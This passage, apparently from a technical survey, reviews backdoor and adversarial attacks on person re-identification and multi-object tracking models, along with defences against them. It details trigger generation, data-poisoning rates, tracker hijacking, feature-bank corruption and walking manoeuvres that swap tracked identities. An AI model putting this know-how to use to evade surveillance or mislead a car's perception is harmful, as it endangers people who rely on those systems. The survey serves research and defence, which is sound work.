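Instead of using one fixed pattern, the attacker generates a new trigger from a *reference image* of the target:

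1. A convolutional network, ResNet-101, extracts features from the reference image, and a *hash layer* compresses them to a code of 128 bits.
2. A second network takes this code and the image to be poisoned. It outputs an almost identical image with the code hidden in faint pixel changes all over it. Hiding data in a picture like this is called *steganography*.
3. During the training of this second network, a decoder tries to recover the code from the altered image, which forces the network to keep the code readable.

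Between the convolutional layers and the hash layer, step 1 reduces each feature map $X_c$ to a single number:

$$g_c = \left(\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c} x^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to strong responses. For responses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the result is 2 with $\alpha = 1$ and about 3.2 with $\alpha = 3$. Sun and colleagues train the hashing network to distinguish people using the triplet loss and the similar circle loss.

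To keep the trigger invisible, the second network also minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{image} = 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_R + 2\,\mathcal{L}_P + \mathcal{L}_C.$$

$\mathcal{L}_R$ measures pixel differences between the original and the altered image, and $\mathcal{L}_P$ estimates how different they look to a person. $\mathcal{L}_C$ comes from a critic trained to tell the two images apart. The loss for recovering the code conflicts with these terms because strengthening the signal makes the code easier to read but also makes the change easier to see.

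In the training set, images of people with even identity numbers carry the codes of people with odd numbers. This spreads the false labels over many identities and hardly changes the number of images per person. At test time, the attacker makes a code from a picture of the new target and hides that code in the query image.

### How well the invisible trigger works

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on Market-1501 and on DukeMTMC-reID, which has 702 people for training and 702 for testing. They used the same trigger generator for several re-ID models. With the trigger in the query image, the rank-10 accuracy of one model, FastReID, was only 1.07 per cent on Market-1501, which is strong evidence of evasion.

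The impersonation attack counted as successful if the target appeared anywhere in the first ten results. On Market-1501, this happened in 91.86 per cent of cases with 38.8 per cent of the training data poisoned, and in 96.94 per cent with 75 per cent poisoned. Rank-10 accuracy on clean queries stayed at or above 96.73 per cent. Even the lower poisoning rate is almost four images in ten, compared with one in ten in the main tracking experiments. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset could realistically poison that many, but one who adds a few images to someone else's dataset is unlikely to reach that rate.

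The meaning of the impersonation result depends on which images carry the trigger. Sun and colleagues define the two goals as follows, where $T(x,\hat{y})$ is image $x$ with the code of target $\hat{y}$:

- **Evasion.** A clean gallery image of the same person as the query $T(x_i,\hat{y})$ must rank below the first $K$ results.
- **Impersonation.** For the same query, a gallery image $T(x_t,\hat{y})$ of a *different* person must rank among the first $K$.

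In the second condition, the gallery image also contains the code. Sun and colleagues also write that the attacked model retrieves images of the target "with the trigger". An attacker would then have to alter the victim's stored images as well as the query. That is much harder than the threat they describe elsewhere, which requires only a triggered query.

Sun and colleagues name MD5 as the hash function. MD5 is a standard function that turns any input into 128 bits, and even slightly different inputs give unrelated outputs. An MD5 code would therefore contain no usable information about the target's appearance. The model could match two images that share a code, but it couldn't infer from the code what an unfamiliar target looks like. However, they also describe a trained layer that preserves identity, and they test codes of other lengths, which plain MD5 does not produce.

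One of their experiments seems to support the case for the trained layer. When they replaced the code with random noise, impersonation succeeded in 0.83 per cent of cases, roughly the rate expected by chance when ten results come from 750 people. They conclude that the reference image is necessary. But if each image received its own noise, no two images shared a trigger, and the attack would have failed whether or not the reference image was necessary. Testing the original codes against a completely clean gallery would settle the question.

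Skipping the hash layer and adding the target's 2,048 features directly to the pixels lowered the success rate to 12.7 per cent. Of the code lengths tested, 128 bits worked best, because shorter codes held too little information about the person and longer ones damaged the picture.

### Defences against the invisible trigger

Sun and colleagues tried four defences:

- A detector that looks for unusual high frequencies in images classified 98.69 per cent of the poisoned images from Market-1501 as clean, and 97.26 per cent of those from DukeMTMC-reID.
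- *Fine-pruning* removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. It lowered the attack's success rate, but accuracy on clean images fell at a similar pace.
- *Februus* finds the image area that most influences the model and paints over it. The attack still succeeded 93.75 per cent of the time, because the trigger covers the whole picture.
- Three detectors of hidden data had accuracies of 49.11, 50.01 and 50.02 per cent, no better than guessing.

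These defenders knew little about the attack. For example, the three detectors of hidden data were trained on images made with StegaStamp, the steganography method on which the attack's generator is modelled, instead of images from the generator itself. In *IntensPure*, Lee, Lee and colleagues report a more general difficulty. Adversarial noise is harder to clean from re-ID images than from a classifier's inputs, because the people in the re-ID images were not in the training set.

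The trigger's main practical weakness is that a person can't wear it. The attacker has to change the image's pixels, which requires access to the image between the camera and the re-ID model.

### Painting a bag into the training data

*DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a trigger that a person can carry. The attacker digitally adds a purple shoulder bag to training pictures, then wears a real one in front of the camera. The attack is poison-only, and the main experiments poison 20 per cent of the data.

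The bag has to look natural in a small, blurry surveillance picture, or the model will learn a pattern that a real bag doesn't match. Sun and colleagues use a *diffusion model*, which generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. They give it a caption, a reference picture of the bag and a box marking where to paint the bag. Pose-estimation software places the box between the person's shoulder and wrist.

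A general diffusion model tends to produce a bag that looks pasted on, so Sun and colleagues correct it with a clean re-ID model. At step $t$, the diffusion model has a noisy representation $z_t$ and an estimate $\epsilon_t$ of the noise in it. It treats $z_t$ as a weighted sum of that noise and a clean representation $c_t$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,c_t + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ describes how much of the picture remains under the noise. The attacker solves the equation for $c_t$ and converts the result to pixels, which gives a preview of the finished picture. The re-ID model tries to identify the person in the preview, both from the whole body and from horizontal strips. The resulting loss $\mathcal{L}_{ReID}$ is large if it can't recognise them. The attacker then corrects the noise estimate:

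$$\hat{\epsilon}_t = \epsilon_t + s(t)\,\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}_{ReID}.$$

The factor $s(t)$ sets the strength of the correction, which steers the picture towards one in which the person remains recognisable. The diffusion model needs no further training.

In Sun and colleagues' tests on PCB, one of their six re-ID models, more realistic training pictures made the attack much more successful. A real bag produced successful impersonation in 43.80 per cent of cases when they had simply pasted the bag into the training pictures, 57.92 per cent with the uncorrected diffusion model and 69.40 per cent with the correction.

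### The trial with a real bag

For the physical test, Sun and colleagues collected 2,478 images of 141 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without the bag. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the first ten results include the right person, first for a benign model and then for a backdoored one, and the percentage in which they include the attacker's target. Each model was trained on either Market-1501 or MSMT17, a larger dataset of 4,101 people.

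| Model | Market-1501, right person | Market-1501, target | MSMT17, right person | MSMT17, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 61.2 → 7.5 | 94.4 | 49.8 → 24.7 | 85.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 53.0 → 11.2 | 91.8 | 39.8 → 22.5 | 84.9 |
| AGW | 15.3 → 6.4 | 82.3 | 46.6 → 21.0 | 89.2 |
| BoT | 19.0 → 7.0 | 84.1 | 46.6 → 43.6 | 69.4 |
| PCB | 52.4 → 14.2 | 69.4 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 82.3 |
| HRNet-18 | 53.4 → 16.6 | 82.5 | 56.0 → 13.1 | 81.7 |

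Sun and colleagues report in their abstract an attack success rate above 90 per cent in both the digital and the physical domain, but only two of the 12 models reach 90 per cent in the physical test. With computer-generated bags, the success rate is at least 95.69 per cent for all six Market-1501 models and ranges from 87.21 to 94.12 per cent for the MSMT17 models.

The effect on evasion varies widely. For Swin trained on Market-1501, the backdoor lowers the share of successful searches by about 54 percentage points. AGW loses only nine points, because the benign version already misses the right person in about 85 per cent of searches. The volunteers' pictures differ from the training data, and re-ID models often perform poorly on such data. BoT trained on MSMT17 loses only three points.

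For impersonation, Sun and colleagues do not report how often a benign model returns the target. They needed this comparison because ordinary re-ID models use bags and clothing as clues. If the target's gallery images also show a purple bag, a benign model might return the target too.

It is also unclear how one bag can make the model retrieve a chosen person. DT-IBA makes a different code for each target, but every wearer of the purple bag presents the same trigger. The model could learn to associate the bag with someone in the training set, which brings back the fixed target class problem. It could also learn to group all bag wearers together, but then the attacker could impersonate only someone else with the bag. Sun and colleagues define the goal as retrieving the target but don't explain how the attacker selects a target the model hasn't encountered.

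An attack that puts the target in the top ten results may not keep the right person out of them. Sun and colleagues trained two models on ClonedPerson, a synthetic dataset, and tested them on 1,200 images of 50 virtual characters with and without the bag. The backdoored Swin returned the target in the top ten in 56.01 per cent of searches and the right person in 86.34 per cent, compared with 89.81 per cent for the benign model. If both figures cover the same searches, at least 42 per cent of the result lists contained both people, and an operator checking all ten pictures in those lists would have found the right person. Sun and colleagues do not report rank-1 accuracy, which would show which person came first.

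A victim might notice the backdoor in some of these models because accuracy on clean images drops. Rank-10 accuracy falls by less than three points on Market-1501, but on MSMT17 it falls from 84.17 to 67.34 per cent for AGW and from 72.40 to 52.57 per cent for HRNet-18.

Sun and colleagues also tried *causality-inspired backdoor defense* (CBD), which first trains a deliberately backdoored model to capture the features a network learns most easily, then trains a second model to avoid them. For Swin on Market-1501, CBD lowered the attack's success rate with a real bag from 94.40 to 86.50 per cent. They attribute the small effect to the trigger resembling a pedestrian's normal features. Every physical test used a purple bag. They tested hats and shoes only in digital images, where the attack succeeded in 91.20 and 94.42 per cent of cases, respectively.

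### Vehicles, and work since 2024

Vehicle re-ID lacks published backdoors even though public data is available. *Day-Night Cross-domain Vehicle Re-identification* (2024) lists several public benchmarks, including VeRi-776, with 776 vehicles and 49,357 images, and VERI-Wild, with 30,671 vehicles and 416,314 images. *Adversarial Attacks on Vehicle Re-identification* used VeRi-776 to test attacks that change the distance between embeddings, but these are adversarial attacks, not backdoors.

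A vehicle backdoor seems feasible, since the training is similar to that for person re-identification and a sticker or roof box would be an easy trigger to add. But results for people may not predict how well it would work. Two cars of the same make and colour can look almost identical, so a vehicle model has to rely on small details. This could make a small trigger more effective, or an ordinary sticker could already confuse a model without a backdoor.

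Recent attacks on person re-ID have also mostly been adversarial. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to find perturbations that also work on other re-ID models. The 2026 work on facial re-ID trains a generator to produce patches for evasion and impersonation. DiffPhysBA seems to be the latest backdoor attack on person re-ID.

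### Searching across cameras and following within one

Both backdoors were built to disrupt searches for the same person in images taken by different cameras at different times. A multi-object tracker may use the same kind of embedding to match a detection in the current frame to tracks from the last few frames of the same camera.

A made-up example shows why success in the first task doesn't guarantee success in the second. Suppose a backdoored model gives a person the embedding (1, 0) without the bag and (0, 1) with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, so it is 0 between a picture with the bag and one without. A search that starts from a picture with the bag will miss all the person's pictures without it, so evasion succeeds.

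If the person wears the bag throughout a video, the embedding is (0, 1) in both frames 50 and 51, so the similarity is 1 and the tracker matches the two detections. The backdoor disturbs this match only when the bag appears or disappears, for example when the person turns round. It could also confuse two people who both wear the bag and walk close together.

These papers count an impersonation as successful if the target is among ten results, whereas a tracker assigns each detection to at most one track. The tracker can choose only from its current tracks, and many trackers also check whether the detection's position fits the track, so a corrupted embedding may not change the identity number.

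## Multi-object trackers: how a triggered failure dies out or spreads

A multi-object tracker can compensate for some of the detection errors that a backdoor causes. If a trigger makes the detector miss a pedestrian for one second, the tracker can fill the gap with predicted positions and keep the pedestrian's identity number the same. But if the trigger makes the detector report a box in slightly the wrong place for two or three frames, the tracker can prolong the error for seconds.

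Two papers describe backdoors in multi-object trackers. The backdoor in *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking via suppressed feature learning* (Zhang and Lang, 2026) makes objects disappear from the tracker's output. *Towards Robust Dual-Trigger Physical Backdoor Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking* uses one trigger to make objects disappear and another to change the size of the box. Both abstracts report strong effects, but they give no numbers and don't describe what happens to a track after the trigger is gone. The relevant measurements come from adversarial attacks on trackers without a backdoor.

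### From detections to tracks

Most of the trackers in these experiments use *tracking-by-detection*, which keeps detection and association as separate stages. On each new frame, such a tracker works through four steps:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now.
2. It pairs the predicted boxes with the boxes from the detector.
3. It corrects each track, using the box paired with it.
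4. It opens tracks for new objects and closes tracks that have gone too long without a box.

The prediction usually comes from a *Kalman filter*, which assumes that an object keeps moving as it did before. Wang, Man and colleagues (2024), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, set out the version in SORT, a simple tracker that uses positions alone. SORT describes an object by the centre $(u,v)$, scale $s$ and aspect ratio $r$ of its box, and by the rates at which the first three of these change. The prediction is

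$$\hat{x}_t = F\,x_{t-1},$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the corrected estimate from the last frame and the matrix $F$ adds each rate of change to the corresponding quantity.

Suppose a box is centred at pixel 400 and moves right by five pixels per frame. The filter predicts 405. If the detector then finds the object at 409, the filter estimates a position in between, perhaps 407, and raises its speed estimate, perhaps to six pixels per frame. This smooths out small errors in the detector's boxes, but it also lets a false box shift the tracker's next prediction.

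To pair boxes with tracks, the tracker computes a distance for every combination, often one minus the overlap (IoU) of the two boxes. The *Hungarian algorithm* then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Because it minimises the total, it can pair a box with a track that isn't the box's closest match.

Some trackers also compare appearance. For each track, they keep a *feature bank*, a store of re-ID embeddings from earlier frames. *BankTweak* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracker that first pairs detections and tracks with similar embeddings, then matches the rest by overlap. The tracker also rejects appearance matches that lie too far from the predicted position, using a distance limit that depends on the Kalman filter's uncertainty.

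Two thresholds determine when a tracker confirms and deletes a track. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020) call them $H$ and $R$ in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*. The tracker confirms a new track only after the detector has found the object in $H$ consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes a track after $R$ consecutive frames without a match, so that a few missed detections don't end it.

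A *joint detection-and-tracking* model detects objects and links them across frames in one network, so a backdoor in it can affect the boxes and the links at once.

### Counting missing boxes and wrong identities

An *identity switch* occurs when the tracker gives an object a different number from the one it had before. *Multiple object tracking accuracy* (MOTA) counts these switches together with missed objects and false boxes:

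$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDSW}{GT}.$$

$FN$ is the number of missed boxes, $FP$ the number of false boxes, $IDSW$ the number of identity switches and $GT$ the number of true boxes in all frames.

*IDF1* measures how consistently each object keeps one number. It pairs every true object with at most one track over the whole video, then counts the boxes that agree with this pairing ($IDTP$), the tracker's boxes that don't ($IDFP$) and the true boxes without a counterpart ($IDFN$):

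$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2\,IDTP}{2\,IDTP + IDFP + IDFN}.$$

The two scores can disagree strongly. The table shows three possible outcomes for a video with one person, visible for 300 frames.

| Tracker's output | Missed boxes | Switches | MOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number throughout | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No box for 150 frames, otherwise one number | 150 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A box in every frame, but a new number for the last 150 | 0 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

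MOTA is better for measuring the effect of a trigger that hides an object. IDF1 is better when the trigger changes an object's identity, because a single identity switch hardly affects MOTA, even if the tracker assigns every later position to the wrong person.

### How long a track survives the trigger

Jia and colleagues set $H$ to 0.2 times the frame rate and $R$ to twice the frame rate, as earlier work recommends. At 30 frames per second, that is 6 and 60 frames. Their tracker combines a Kalman filter with matching by overlap, as do the driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware. Other trackers may use different values of $H$ and $R$, so the times below apply only to this configuration.

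Suppose a tracker has assigned ID 1 to a pedestrian walking at a steady speed, and a trigger makes the detector miss the pedestrian in every frame from then on.

| Length of the trigger | Track 1 | After the trigger has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 frames (0.5 s) | continues on predictions | the pedestrian keeps number 1 |
| 59 frames (just under 2 s) | continues on predictions | the pedestrian keeps number 1 |
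| 60 frames (2 s) | deleted | a new number after 6 detections |

In the first two cases, the tracker hides the failure from any system that uses its predicted positions, which may include a self-driving car's planning software. Such a system receives an unbroken track. If the tracker reported only matched boxes, the output would show a gap, but the track would keep the same number afterward. In the third case, the pedestrian stays out of the output for another 0.2 seconds after the detector recovers.

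The pedestrian's steady speed matters as much as the 60-frame limit. Suppose they are 40 pixels wide, have been moving at two pixels per frame and stop just as the trigger appears. The predicted box keeps moving at that speed. After ten frames it is 20 pixels away and the overlap is 0.33, but after 11 frames the overlap is 0.29, and a tracker that requires 0.3 will no longer match the pedestrian to track 1. If the trigger disappears at that point, the pedestrian gets a new number six frames later, and track 1 continues as a false object along an empty path for another 43 frames after that. A tracker with a feature bank could still recognise the pedestrian by appearance if the detection lies within its distance limit.

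A flickering trigger is much less effective against an existing track, because a single matched detection resets the count of misses to zero. If the trigger fails in one frame in every 60, the track never reaches the limit on misses, even though the trigger works more than 98 per cent of the time. Jia and colleagues say that erasing an object this way requires a success rate of at least 98 per cent, and that no attack on detectors achieved this at the time.

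That threshold is less strict if the trigger stays in view and its failures are random. If each frame succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average wait for $n$ successes in a row is

$$\frac{p^{-n}-1}{1-p}$$

frames. Deleting an existing track takes a run of 60 misses. An object that carries the trigger from the moment it enters the scene has no track yet, and gets one only after a run of six detections. The table applies the formula to both cases.

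| Share of frames in which the trigger hides the object | Average time until an existing track ends | Average time until a new object gets a track |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically never | 4 seconds |
| 80% | 30 hours | 11 minutes |
| 90% | 3 minutes | 10 hours |
| 95% | 14 seconds | 26 days |

These times are only a rough guide, because real failures cluster. A person who turns away from the camera may hide a printed trigger for a whole second, which would be long enough to confirm a track. Even so, the columns differ so much that the attacker's timing must matter. A trigger that works in 80 per cent of frames would be almost useless against an existing track but quite effective for someone who is already wearing it when they enter the scene. FSBA has a similar advantage in single-object tracking when its trigger is in the first frame, though for a different reason.

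### When the tracker prolongs the error

In 2020, Jia and colleagues showed that an attacker could use the Kalman filter's corrections instead of fighting them. Their *tracker hijacking* is an adversarial attack on an untampered system. A patch on the back of a car makes the detector drop the car's true box and report a similar one, shifted to the side. The attacker chooses the shift $\delta$ by solving

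$$\max_{\delta}\; M(d+\delta,\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(d+\delta,\tau)\le\lambda,$$

where $d$ is the true box, $\tau$ is the car's track, $M$ is the cost of matching them and $\lambda$ is the highest cost that the tracker accepts. The result is the largest shift that still counts as the same car. A further condition keeps the false box close enough to the patch for the patch to influence it.

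The filter treats the shift as movement and gives the track a false speed. When the patch stops working, the car's real box may be too far from the predicted one to match. With the settings above, the old track then keeps drifting for up to two seconds, and the real car is missing from the output for 0.2 seconds until the tracker confirms a new track. A parked car could seem to pull into the road, or a car ahead could seem to move out of the way.

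Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 driving clips selected from a random sample of 100. The attack needed two to three frames on average, and sometimes only one. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only tried to erase the box succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that a slightly wrong box can do more harm than a missing one.

The evidence for a physical version is weaker. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking*, note that the earlier work did not evaluate how well its patches moved the box. They developed another way to generate patches and attacked two frames in each of ten clips. The attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time against the detector YOLO v3 and 80 per cent against a detector from Baidu Apollo. But they added the patches in software and used a different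 one in each frame, so a real attacker would need something like a screen or projector.

A backdoor could produce the same sequence if its trigger shifted boxes instead of removing them. A printed trigger would be easier to use than a changing patch, but it would keep the box shifted while visible. The tracker would then follow the shifted box, and the identity might not change until the trigger appeared or disappeared.

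### Corrupting the feature bank

Shin and colleagues' BankTweak, also an adversarial attack, swaps the identities of two people without moving their boxes. It adds faint noise to five frames, and the swap persists in the clean frames that follow. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector and the re-ID network, and must alter the video before it reaches the tracker, for example by intercepting a surveillance camera's data.

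BankTweak spends three frames preparing the feature banks so that the swap lasts after the noise stops. If it simply made person A look like person B, and B like A, both people would match their own banks again once the noise stopped, because each bank already holds the right person's embedding. In the table, X and Y are artificial embeddings that resemble neither person, and A starts with number 1 and B with number 2.

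| Attacked frame | A's embedding resembles | B's embedding resembles | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | correct |
| 2 | B | Y | correct |
| 3 | X | A | correct |
| 4 | Y | B (unaltered) | exchanged |
| 5 | A (unaltered) | X | exchanged |

In frame 1, neither person matches a bank by appearance, so the tracker falls back on overlap. Both are in their predicted positions, and the tracker stores X in bank 1 and Y in bank 2. In frames 2 and 3, it adds B's appearance to bank 1 and A's to bank 2, again without changing the numbers.

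In frame 4, A looks like Y, which only bank 2 contains. Shin and colleagues give typical cosine distances, where a lower value means a closer match. If A and B keep their correct ID numbers, the distances are 0.90 for A and 0.02 for B, a total of 0.92. If the numbers are swapped, each distance is 0.07, a total of 0.14. The Hungarian algorithm minimizes the total, so it swaps the numbers even though B fits its own bank better, and the tracker stores B's clean embedding in bank 1. In frame 5, the tracker stores A's clean embedding in bank 2. From then on, each person's most recent clean embedding is in the other's bank, so the swap persists without further noise.

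They tested the attack on two pedestrian benchmarks, MOT17 and MOT20, using MOTDT and two trackers that combine movement and appearance, DeepSORT and StrongSORT. The table gives IDF1 in per cent for DeepSORT and StrongSORT. The scores leave out the attacked frames, so they measure the effect that remains after the attack.

| Benchmark | Tracker | No attack | Hijacking | BankTweak | Identity switches, no attack → BankTweak |
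|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17 | DeepSORT | 79.78 | 75.37 | 58.01 | 173 → 877 |
| | StrongSORT | 75.41 | 74.32 | 61.84 | 111 → 712 |
| MOT20 | DeepSORT | 85.80 | 72.85 | 58.54 | 1,821 → 16,669 |
| | StrongSORT | 86.63 | 83.69 | 69.38 | 943 → 10,014 |

In all these tests, Shin and colleagues set the limit on distance from the predicted position to its maximum. They argue that this counters hijacking with little loss of accuracy, because the displaced object still falls within the wider limit. This works for StrongSORT on MOT17, which loses about one point, but DeepSORT on MOT20 still loses almost 13, so the remedy is only partial. The wider limit also strengthens BankTweak, because the tracker can then swap the identities of people who are further apart.

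Shin and colleagues describe the exchange as permanent, but they tested it for only 11 frames after the attack. They cut the videos into 30-frame segments and attacked frames 15 to 19. The exchange may well last longer, because each bank keeps collecting embeddings of the wrong person. It is unknown whether it lasts through a crossing or a long gap in detection.

In one of their control tests, which left out the last two attacked frames, DeepSORT's IDF1 on MOT17 fell only from 79.78 to 77.52. Three frames of badly distorted embeddings did little harm as long as the boxes stayed in place. A backdoor in a re-ID network that changes a person's embedding when a bag comes into view might fail in the same way, because the tracker would match the person by overlap, store the new embedding in the bank and recognise it in the next frame.

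BankTweak needs a different embedding in each frame, tailored to two particular people, so an ordinary trigger could not easily reproduce the full attack. But the attack does show that an error can persist after its cause is gone, once a tracker has stored it.

### An exchange of identities without any false detection

Wang and colleagues exchange two people's numbers by movement alone. In this attack, AdvTraj, the attacker is a pedestrian whom the tracker already follows, and the detector works correctly throughout. The numbers change places when the exchanged pairing has the smaller total distance:

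$$d(a,\hat{b}) + d(b,\hat{a}) < d(a,\hat{a}) + d(b,\hat{b}).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the detected boxes of the attacker and the target, and $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$ are their predicted boxes.

An attacker can do this by speeding up behind the target and then braking. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and at the same height. The filter predicts from the attacker's earlier speed that it will be at pixel 109, but the attacker has braked and is at 97. The filter predicts that the target will be at 100, and the target is at 103.

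| Pairing | Attacker's overlap | Target's overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
| Exchanged | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.60 |

The exchanged pairing has the higher total overlap, and so the smaller total distance. This is possible only because the target deviates slightly from the prediction. If the filter predicts the target's box perfectly, an exchange can at best equal the correct pairing in a tracker that simply maximises total overlap.

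In simulation, the attacker's software chooses each step by gradient descent. It uses the camera's position and optics to calculate how a step would change the attacker's box in the picture, and it limits the attacker to 3.5 metres per second. Against SORT, the attack used knowledge of the tracker's workings and caused identity exchanges in all of 100 random trials in each of three settings. The same paths caused exchanges in 45 to 93 per cent of trials on five other trackers. Random crossings between identical-looking pedestrians did so in no more than 16 per cent. The simulator supplied perfect boxes, whereas a real attacker would also face errors in the boxes.

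Wang and colleagues then had a person carry out two simpler manoeuvres in front of real cameras. In one, the person hurried up behind the target and stopped, and in the other, they waited ahead of the target and set off quickly as the target passed. The table gives the results for a rooftop camera as percentages, with the rate of accidental exchanges in ordinary crossings in brackets.

| Tracker | Uses appearance | Similar clothes | Different clothes |
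|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | no | 30 (8) | 32.5 (6) |
| ByteTrack | no | 40 (12) | 30 (8) |
| OC-SORT | no | 27.5 (6) | 32.5 (6) |
| Deep OC-SORT | yes | 45 (14) | 22.5 (10) |
| BoT-SORT | yes | 6.5 (4) | 5 (2) |
| StrongSORT | yes | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

A test here counts as a success if at least one of the two people received the other's number, a looser standard than the full exchange in simulation. The manoeuvres still clearly raised the success rate on four of the six trackers. StrongSORT resisted them in almost every test. It uses a variant of the Kalman filter that adapts its uncertainty, and it smooths tracks along curved paths. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features may explain the resistance, but they did not test each separately.

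Matching people by appearance does not fully prevent identity swaps, because the box around a person who overlaps someone else contains parts of both. DeepSORT, which relies mainly on appearance, swapped identities in 22.5 to 40 per cent of ordinary crossings and in 50 to 75 per cent of attacks.

These identity exchanges happen only when a second person is nearby and there is a gap between predicted and detected positions. A backdoor that hides or resizes a box could create such a gap. The same one-second disappearance might therefore do no harm on an empty pavement but cause the tracker to swap two people's identities in a crowd. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a backdoor.

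### Backdoors that make objects disappear

Zhang and Lang published their poison-only attack in *Pattern Recognition* in August 2026. It requires altering only a small part of the training data. Objects with the trigger then evade the trained tracker.

The trigger is *sample-specific*, meaning it differs from one sample to the next, unlike BadTrack's fixed chessboard. Zhang and Lang optimise it using the network's feature maps at several scales. They describe the method as feature-map suppression, so the trigger presumably weakens the signals the network uses to recognise an object.

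They also analyse the motion between frames to decide which frames to poison, but the abstract doesn't give the rule. Neighbouring video frames are often almost identical, so choosing frames with more movement may provide more varied examples for the same number of poisoned frames, which would mainly help the network learn the trigger. It might also select moments when the tracker's predictions are least reliable, which would help the failure get past the association step.

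In their abstract, Zhang and Lang report that the attack significantly degrades both tracking-by-detection and joint detection-and-tracking models. This is plausible for a trigger that suppresses an object's features. A tracking-by-detection system can bridge missed detections for a limited time, but it can't start a track for an object that never gets a box. A joint model needs the same features to find the object.

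However, a lower overall score would not show how the tracker handles the failure. If an object carries the trigger for a whole video, the tracker may never confirm a track for it, in which case the limit of 60 missed frames never applies. To measure smoothing, an experiment would have to add the trigger to an object that already has a track, remove the trigger after 15, 60 or 120 frames, and record which track number the object then gets. It would also have to vary $H$ and $R$. Zhang and Lang say they will release their code, which would make such tests easier.

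### Two triggers and a false size

*Towards Robust Dual-Trigger Physical Backdoor Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking* also describes a poison-only attack. The attacker adds two triggers to a few video frames. One trigger makes the object disappear and the other resizes its box. A contrastive loss helps keep the model from confusing the two, and the attacker randomly transforms the triggers while optimising them to imitate physical conditions. According to the abstract, the attack significantly degraded state-of-the-art trackers in both digital and physical experiments.

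The resizing trigger's effect on a track should depend on how much the box changes size. If a box keeps its centre and shape but shrinks to a fraction $k$ of its width and height, its overlap with the predicted box is $k^2$. If its width and height grow by a factor $k$, the overlap is $1/k^2$. The table is for a tracker that matches boxes by overlap, with a minimum of 0.3, and uses the settings from the earlier example.

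| New width and height | Overlap with predicted box | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | same track, wrong size |
| 60% | 0.36 | same track, wrong size |
| 50% | 0.25 | no match, so a second track starts |
| 150% | 0.44 | same track, wrong size |
| 200% | 0.25 | no match, so a second track starts |

A moderate change in box size would keep the identity intact, and the Kalman filter would help the false size persist. Because the filter also tracks how fast the scale changes, it could briefly predict that the box will keep shrinking after the detector's boxes have settled at the new size. If a car estimates distance from box size, a smaller box could make a pedestrian seem further away.

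A more extreme change would probably break the match. The tracker would continue the original track from predictions and give the resized box a new number after six frames. If the trigger disappeared within two seconds and the person had kept a steady speed, the normal box would match the original track again and the person would get the old number back. If the trigger lasted longer, the tracker would have dropped the original track, and the person would get a third number.

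## 2022 to 2026: why defences built for image classifiers do poorly on video

Researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers, and many need a fixed list of classes, which a single-object tracker doesn't have. The defences that can run on a tracker did little against the FSBA and BadTrack attacks. Fine-tuning on clean data worked best, but it only weakened the backdoors. Some newer defences suit object detectors better, but their published tests used still images.

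### What the classifier defences assume

*Trigger inversion*, the approach of Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model by finding the smallest change that leads to each class. If the change for class $k$ has size $s_k$, a common measure is the anomaly index

$$A_k = \frac{|1/s_k - m|}{\text{MAD}},$$

where $m$ is the median of the values $1/s_k$ over all classes and MAD is the median distance of those values from $m$. Suppose the smallest changes for five classes cover 100, 110, 90, 105 and 20 pixels. The last class has an index of 44, far above the usual alarm threshold of 2.

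A single-object tracker has no classes, so a defence can't compare them to find one that stands out. A defender could instead search for a patch that makes the tracker lose any object, but finding one wouldn't prove that the tracker has a backdoor, because an attacker can also optimise a patch to mislead a clean tracker.

*Input mixing* tests each input as it arrives. STRIP, the best-known method, blends other pictures into the input and measures the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities. A clean photograph blended this way might get probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three classes, which gives an entropy of 1.09. If a trigger keeps the probabilities at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.11, and STRIP flags the input. A tracker produces scores for positions instead of probabilities for classes. FSBA and BadTrack also make the true position score worse, so their triggers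 may make the tracker less certain, whereas STRIP flags unusual certainty.

*Data filtering* searches the training set for poisoned examples. Activation clustering, for instance, takes all the examples with one label, splits them into two clusters by the model's internal features, and treats the smaller cluster as poisoned if the two are clearly separate. In a tracking dataset, the "target" and "background" labels don't exist until the training code crops the frames. A defender could cluster the crops labelled as background, but these contain everything from grass to other pedestrians, so BadTrack's chessboards might not form one of the two clusters. The victim of FSBA can't filter the training data because they never receive it.

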